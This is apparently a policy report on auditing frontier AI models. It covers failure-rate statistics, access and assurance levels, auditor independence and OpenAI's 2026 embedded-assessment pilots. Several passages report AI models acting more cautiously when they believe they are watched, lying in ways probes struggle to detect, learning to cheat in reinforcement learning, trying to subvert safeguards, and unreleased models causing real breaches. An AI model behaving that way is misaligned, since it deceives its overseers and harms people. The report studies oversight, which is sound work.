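If a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

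| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is slightly too high for so few trials.)

The auditor's 300 clean attempts are therefore just enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. One failure would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%.

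A safeguard's failure rate of 1% may still be far too high, because an attacker who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. This is feasible for short questions that a computer can send and score. But if each trial is a two-hour task for an AI agent, 30,000 trials take 60,000 hours, or almost seven years, unless the auditor can run many at once.

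Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on requests may prevent evaluators who have only the commercial product from running enough tests to get statistically significant results. A foreign government testing a model through an ordinary account would have the same problem.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that the 300 attempts are really 30 requests, each in ten different wordings. If the filter always treats the ten wordings alike, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

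n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5%. A clean run can't show how strong the correlation is, because every result is the same. The auditor has to estimate it from other tests or assume the worst.

Unrepresentative trials are a greater danger. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the auditor tried. Suppose 2% of real attackers use a new jailbreak that always works and that the auditor has never heard of. The auditor could run 30,000 trials without a failure and report a failure rate below 0.01% when the true rate was 2%. More trials of the same kind would make the estimate look more precise but leave it just as wrong. The true rate would probably rise as more attackers learned of the jailbreak.

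Fixing failures can create a similar error. If the auditor finds three successful attacks, the developer patches the system against them, and the auditor repeats the same set of attacks, a clean result shows that the patches work on those attacks. It is weak evidence about other attacks, so the auditor needs to test with a new set.

The model may also respond differently to an auditor than to an attacker. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different people. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when told they were talking to employees of AI companies. If they respond to auditors in the same way, an audit will make the safeguards look better than they are. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is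 being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an auditor would do well to combine records of real use with attacks that nobody has yet tried outside a test.

### What each kind of access adds

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three categories. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought. Grey-box access adds part of the model's internal state, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete and lets the auditor examine every internal calculation and train the model further.

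Black-box access is enough to discover that a safeguard fails, because a single successful attack proves it. More access helps when the attacks do not succeed. An auditor cannot tell from one reply whether the model was almost certain to refuse or only narrowly did so, but the word probabilities can show the difference. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether a little extra training would remove the refusals, as someone who stole the weights might try to do.

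Researchers define the access labels differently, so a government should ask exactly what access an audit includes. For example, Charnock and colleagues classify word probabilities as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include the closely related raw scores in the black-box access for their least demanding audits.

An auditor can also search the training data for the test questions, which would show that the model may have memorised the answers, or for dangerous biological material that the developer claims to have removed. Auditors can learn things from company records that they can't learn from the model. Logs of computing power may point to a large training run that the company never mentioned, and meeting notes may show that managers overruled the safety team.

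An evaluator's access also depends on how much time it is given. The British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with so little time will mostly run existing tests, and has little chance to design one for the new model or find the cause of a strange result.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

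| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Nobody knows how large a jump in capability is until someone has tested the model. A developer that expects a minor update may offer only AL1 access, which may be too limited to show that the update was larger than expected.

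Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model's interior each probe could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran experiments instead of looking for a general formula because they expected the trade-offs to differ from task to task.

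In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the small probes, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's answers.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest and manipulated responses. Probes with access only to the final answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Probes with access to the model's internals averaged about 0.7. More queries may therefore not help an auditor who suspects deception.

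The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A probe with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, which scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of internal access without revealing the whole model, at least for this task.

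These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie the probes weren't trained on. With full access and all the data, the average was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on others. On one new kind, where models chose a different answer because the user had harmful intentions, two of the probes did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, possibly because the probes learned details specific to the lies in the training data. An auditor who tested a lie detector only on the kind of lie it was trained on would greatly overrate it.

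The experiments are simpler than a real audit. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input features, and the main comparisons used the best of 64 runs. Goyal and colleagues also knew which replies were lies, which an auditor usually does not. The exact exchange rates between access and data will probably not carry over to frontier models. But the failure on new kinds of lies is a good reason to distrust any detector that auditors have tested on only one kind.

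### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use access, time and scepticism to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Some, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
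| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Moderate, and based mainly on evidence the auditor gathered | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
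| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the findings, so a company could receive an AAL-3 report concluding that its safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates are loose, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle to a lower-level audit for a large developer.

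For the claim about Heron, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no way past the filter in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor would also reproduce the developer's tests and confirm that customers get the same model and filter. An AAL-3 auditor would watch for changes to the filter over several years. At AAL-4, the auditor would check whether the company was secretly running an unfiltered copy, partly by using the cryptographic checks that governments might one day use on each other.

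Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

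An Illinois audit could fall short of AAL-1, which includes tests and staff interviews that the Act does not expressly guarantee. A foreign government that suspects a developer of hiding something faces a more serious problem, because AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to Capital One, an American bank. An AI auditor could leak weights or a list of working jailbreaks. Auditors who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to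 another.

Other industries have ways to limit these risks. Auditors can read sensitive papers in a supervised room, use laptops that the company monitors, and divide the work so that nobody sees everything. In mergers, "clean teams" examine confidential information but take no part in decisions where knowing that information would create a conflict of interest. These measures are ready to use, but they take staff time. A company that controls the room and the laptop may also learn what the auditor is looking for.

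A developer can offer structured access to the model itself. The auditor sends an analysis to an interface, which runs it on the model's internal state and returns the result without releasing the weights. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, can hide the developer's model from the auditor and also hide the auditor's questions from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until enclaves work for frontier models, auditors will often have to choose between revealing their tests and doing without some access.

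Audits can also improve security, because reviewers sometimes find weaknesses that the company's own staff missed. Homewood and colleagues think this benefit may outweigh the added risk. Banks and cloud providers, which have strong reasons to protect their data, already let private firms review their security.

### Too few auditors

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risks from AI. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. However, the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well under competent regulators, and fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry.

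There may not be enough qualified people for that assumption to hold. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that the supply falls well short of what the most demanding proposals would need. One such proposal, the Mass Wins Act, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating it in mid-November.

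If such a law covered six developers, auditors would have to complete 24 pieces of work a year. If each took ten people three months, the audits would need 60 people working full-time. Sixty is a small number for an accounting firm, but hardly any accountants can look for hidden behaviour in a frontier model, and many of the people with that skill work for the developers. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. This would require still more specialists.

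Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to increase the supply of auditors. A lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or computer security for part of an audit and take responsibility for the whole audit. Academics and graduate students could train as auditors and work part-time. An accreditation scheme could certify people at different levels, so that a newcomer could run tests before being allowed to lead an audit. Limited legal protection for auditors would also help, because a small firm may avoid auditing the riskiest models if the developer could sue it over an honest but damaging report.

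More auditors will not help much if each works to a different standard. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Common standards would also make it easier for countries to use each other's audits. Writing the standards will occupy some of the experts who would otherwise conduct audits, at least at first.

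Auditors also have to be available when they are needed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) urges developers to begin hosting outside assessors now, starting with assessments of model alignment and of internal monitoring and security controls for AI agents, though it acknowledges that this requires more evaluators. In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing itself while the private auditing profession grows. Officials would then see some test results without waiting for a company or its auditor to report them.

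## Can an auditor paid by the developer be independent?

Under the Illinois Act, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor and can hire a different one the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The auditor can usually be lenient without telling an outright lie, for example by stopping tests a week early, accepting an explanation without checking it, or describing a serious failure as an "area for improvement".

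A simple inequality describes the problem. An auditor gains from a lenient report when

q × V > d × P

V is the value of future work for the client, and q is how much an honest bad finding raises the chance of losing that work. P is the penalty for a misleading report, including damage to the auditor's reputation, and d is the chance that someone discovers it. If future work is worth $2 million and an honest bad finding raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $1 million on average. If one misleading report in five is discovered, the penalty must exceed $5 million for honesty to be more profitable. Many auditors would be honest even with a smaller penalty, but a government relying on their reports cannot tell which ones.

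### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Four economists, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, of 233 plants, they made several changes for two years:

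- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of readings under the old system wrongly put a plant within a limit. The new arrangement reduced this to about 6%. Auditing firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

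Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them. Better audits would have achieved less if the regulator had not acted on the reports.

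The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks their work, but weaker evidence for the effect of any single change, because the economists introduced the changes together. A government that copied only the central payment could not expect the same result.

The reform would also be harder to copy for frontier AI because so few companies would be involved. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas an AI law might cover six developers, with four qualified auditors. Under random assignment, each auditor would return to the same developer about once every four years, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms. Rules against conflicts of interest could leave only one or two auditors to choose from. Rechecking a random 20% of six annual audits would cover only about one a year, though an overseer could instead repeat a fifth of the tests in every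 audit.

An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney emissions. Two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, which they can compare with the legal limit to see whether the plant complies, but competent AI auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company has "substantially complied" with its safety framework. An overseer could still repeat capability tests and check whether logs exist, so a false statement about either would be fairly easy to disprove.

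### The dispute over private verifiers

California's SB 813 lets the state approve private verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act would license them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, set out the theory behind such schemes in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and require developers to buy oversight from a private regulator it had licensed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a related scheme of independent verification organisations.

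Supporters of private verification point out that governments struggle to hire specialists and to revise rules as quickly as the technology changes. Private verifiers could pay more and compete to invent better tests, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. The weak point is that developers can choose among licensed verifiers and may prefer the least demanding one.

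Scholl, who opposes private verifiers, uses the example of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Since the 1970s, the organisations that sell bonds have usually paid for the ratings, and a bank could take a new security to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best grade. The agencies had long-standing reputations to protect, but in 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

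The comparison fits frontier AI well. Both markets have a few large clients that can switch providers. Financial rules also gave the ratings official weight, much as SB 813 lets a company cite an audit in court. An investor or a judge may then rely on the rating or audit without asking how the agency or auditor reached its conclusion.

Supporters of private verifiers can fairly reply that governments recognised the rating agencies without properly supervising them. A 2006 US law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, by contrast, the government would monitor whether licensed firms achieved the required outcomes and could withdraw a licence.

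That reply depends on the government being able to recognise a bad verifier. A financial regulator can count how many triple-A securities fail, though it finds out late. An AI regulator cannot tell good verifiers from bad ones by counting catastrophes, because both may have none for years. It would have to repeat some of their tests and examine near misses, which requires some of the same specialists whose scarcity was the reason for using private verifiers.

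Government inspectors do not need to win clients, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow may discourage them from reporting bad news. In some cases, another country has reason to trust a private auditor more than an official, particularly when the official's government uses the model for defence.

### Remedies

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the inequality.

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor | Difficulty in frontier AI |
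| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment by government | Lowers q, because the developer cannot drop a strict auditor | Few auditors are qualified and free of conflicts |
| Pooled fees | Lowers q, because no single developer controls the auditor's income | The developer still controls access |
| Rotation | Lowers V, because the work ends on a fixed date | A new auditor needs months to learn the company's systems |
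| Liability | Raises P, because a negligent auditor can lose in court | A small firm cannot pay for a catastrophe and may refuse risky clients |
| An overseer of auditors | Raises d by repeating tests and inspecting files | The overseer needs scarce experts and can itself become too friendly with the industry |

Rotation also gives auditors a reason to be careful, because they know a successor will read their files. It works best when there are many firms. If there were only four, a developer that disliked its current auditor could wait for the next one.

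Liability deters negligence only up to the amount the auditor can pay. A firm with $10 million in assets and insurance risks the same $10 million whether its negligence contributes to $50 million or $5 billion of damage. A regulator may also hesitate to ruin one of the few qualified firms. The 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, left large companies with four major accounting firms to choose from.

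Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded mainly by fees on the companies they audit. Companies kept the right to choose their auditors, but the inspections made it more likely that someone would notice a bad audit.

Assignment is harder to get through a legislature. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study of the idea, and regulators never introduced it. California could meet the same resistance if it considers assigning AI auditors, as its experts suggested. Combining assignment and pooled fees with an overseer who repeats some of the tests would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. If legislators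 reject assignment, the overseer is the most valuable remaining remedy, because it is the only one that produces evidence about whether an audit was accurate.

### Dependence without payment

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR uses these for research as well as evaluations. In this case, V in the inequality represents future access, which may matter more to a research group than a fee.

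Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR gave unusually direct evidence of this after investigating the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Both groups stood by their findings but acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their motive was reasonable, since a company that regrets inviting investigators may not do so again, but readers cannot tell what a less worried investigator would have written.

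The problem became more pressing as developers began to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work temporarily inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long worked on site, but they have legal powers to enter, while an AI assessor needs the developer's invitation.

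### September promises and October contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors even if its competitors did not. He wanted the assessors to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" soon afterwards.

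OpenAI then published principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But it needs an end date, or a company can postpone an embarrassing report for as long as the repair takes. Software security researchers often allow 90 days.

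The September letter on standards for evaluators called for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In the negotiations that followed, the developers asked for much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

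The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees observe the assessors at work, and barring assessors from working at two developers at once. The second measure would protect secrets but worsen the shortage of assessors. It would also prevent one team from comparing two companies' practices, which would help a government decide which developer is riskier.

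Trade secrets and safety evidence often overlap, so what an auditor can publish depends heavily on how the contract is worded. One contract that Reuters saw lets the developer refuse publication of confidential information. If "confidential" covers everything an outsider doesn't already know, the developer can block almost any interesting finding.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

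Anthropic's distinction between familiar and new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. The company would have the most control over reports by new evaluators, who have the least reason to protect it. Anthropic had already named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October it was still working out what Faculty could access and how it would report.

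Faculty also has a conflict of interest that a ban on direct payment would miss. In December 2025, its parent company, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell large businesses services based on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. A damaging report on Claude by Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, and there is no evidence that Faculty has softened its findings. Enron's auditor also had other business at stake, so a regulator would still want Accenture to disclose how much it earns from the partnership.

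Earlier arrangements gave developers considerable control over what evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring under tighter publication terms. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

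### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that they were apparently fired for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, but leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The former employees later warned that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded assessors.

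One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access the week he left. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer.

Even if OpenAI was entitled to dismiss all three, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. An employee who is unsure whether a document is confidential can avoid trouble by not mentioning it. Assessors often rely on employees to tell them which documents to request, so this silence would make a formal right of access less useful. A contract could reduce the problem by stating that good-faith answers to an assessor are never grounds for discipline.

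### The pilots of 16 November

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The pilots' terms differ considerably, and some remain unclear.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, if both sides agree on scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining models' internals |
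| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; a longer study planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training, test and monitoring records | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
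| Staff contact | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Two reports, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | Its own report, after redaction, but no results on internal-only models | Findings and lessons as the work proceeds, after redaction |

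In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If cheating earns the reward, the model can learn to cheat, so a large reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to look for misalignment.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its work into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable if it did. The third question matters most for early warning because it covers models that OpenAI has not released. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data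 merely because it might be unfavourable.

Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

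Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of "non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce's main protection is its right to disclose when the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers would then know to discount a reassuring report, but they would not learn what was missing.

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an audit. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The research may still be valuable, since a company can learn a great deal from consultants, but an outside government should give Goodfire's public findings less weight than those of an assessor that chose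 its own questions.

### Objections and OpenAI's answer

Critics focused on how far the pilots fell short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce said before the launch that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

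Slack access would help assessors because formal documents usually record decisions after the arguments are over. Staff might write in a safety case that a test was adequate, while messages from the previous week show that two engineers disagreed. Messages also contain personal information and unrelated trade secrets, so OpenAI has some reason to refuse unlimited access. It could instead let assessors search the channels where staff discuss the models and tests under review.

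The restrictions on conversations are harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. An employee who wants to report a concealed problem would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

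Having the company confirm employees' statements has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But it also gives the company a say over the evidence that would be most useful when its official account is wrong. Apollo can disclose a refusal, which reduces the damage. A report that OpenAI had refused to confirm five statements about monitoring failures would be a warning, but a regulator would need the statements themselves to act.

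METR's scope is also narrower than it wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the agreed scope extremely narrow but accepted that the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. The larger omission thezvi identifies is that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the main question in an Illinois audit.

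Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. Some variation is unavoidable because the assessors study different things. But separate terms let OpenAI offer better access to an assessor it prefers, and they make the four reports harder to compare. Standard minimum terms would take away much of OpenAI's bargaining power over assessors.

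OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

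OpenAI's answer is a fair defence of a pilot. METR and Redwood had one researcher each in the summer exercise, whereas Apollo alone now has six people for four months, and no law required OpenAI to invite any of them. But the answer does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September if the company was not ready to give it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord is vaguer about access than Altman's pledge, so it is easier to satisfy.

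### How the pilots compare with a published design

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mainly by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, recommends that assessors have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This is a more useful standard than "employee-like access". It is less than unlimited access, since few employees can see everything.

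| Question | Recommended design | November pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do assessors examine? | Model alignment, monitoring of internal agents, and the agents' security controls and permissions | Mostly alignment, with some work on monitoring; no pilot devoted to permissions |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as comparable staff; the developer gives specific reasons for any refusal | Selected models and records, approved staff and no internal Slack |
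| How long do they stay, and when? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| What terms protect them? | Agreed rights to access, independence and legal protection | Agreed scopes; OpenAI approves staff at least for Transluce |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A report from Transluce and two from Apollo, with redactions |
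| Who hears serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee |

The pilots do best on escalation within the company. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report and can therefore act on evidence that the public never sees. However, the committee is part of the Foundation's board, so it is not an outside check, as a regulator would be.

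They do worst on duration. Transluce's pilot ends in mid-January at the earliest, and a developer can change its models and monitoring several times before the next study. Shorter visits also make it easier for a developer to prepare for the assessors, as a restaurant might clean its kitchen before an announced inspection. A continuous presence would make such preparation harder to keep up, but it would also give assessors more time to become friendly with the staff they are checking. Rotating individual assessors while keeping the same organisation could limit this without losing everything the team has learned.

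The paper also asks the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, a plan for adopting them, and later progress reports. This takes little effort and makes findings harder to ignore. If Transluce found that an alignment test missed an important kind of deception, readers could check three months later whether OpenAI had replaced the test.

The restriction on internal-only models is the largest problem for governments that want early warning. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. If it found that an unreleased model deceives its developers far more often than the public ones do, the safety committee would learn this, but a foreign government would read only about the released models. The GovAI-led paper proposes eventually letting assessors take particularly serious, unresolved concerns to an appropriate government body. Transluce's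 published terms do not list any government as a recipient of its findings.

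## What did outside investigations of the 2026 incidents show?

Unreleased OpenAI models caused the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the breaches of Australia's Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was training or testing the models internally, so no foreign government could have examined them beforehand. Outsiders learned of the incidents from what the victims noticed and what OpenAI found and chose to report.

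### The Hugging Face breach

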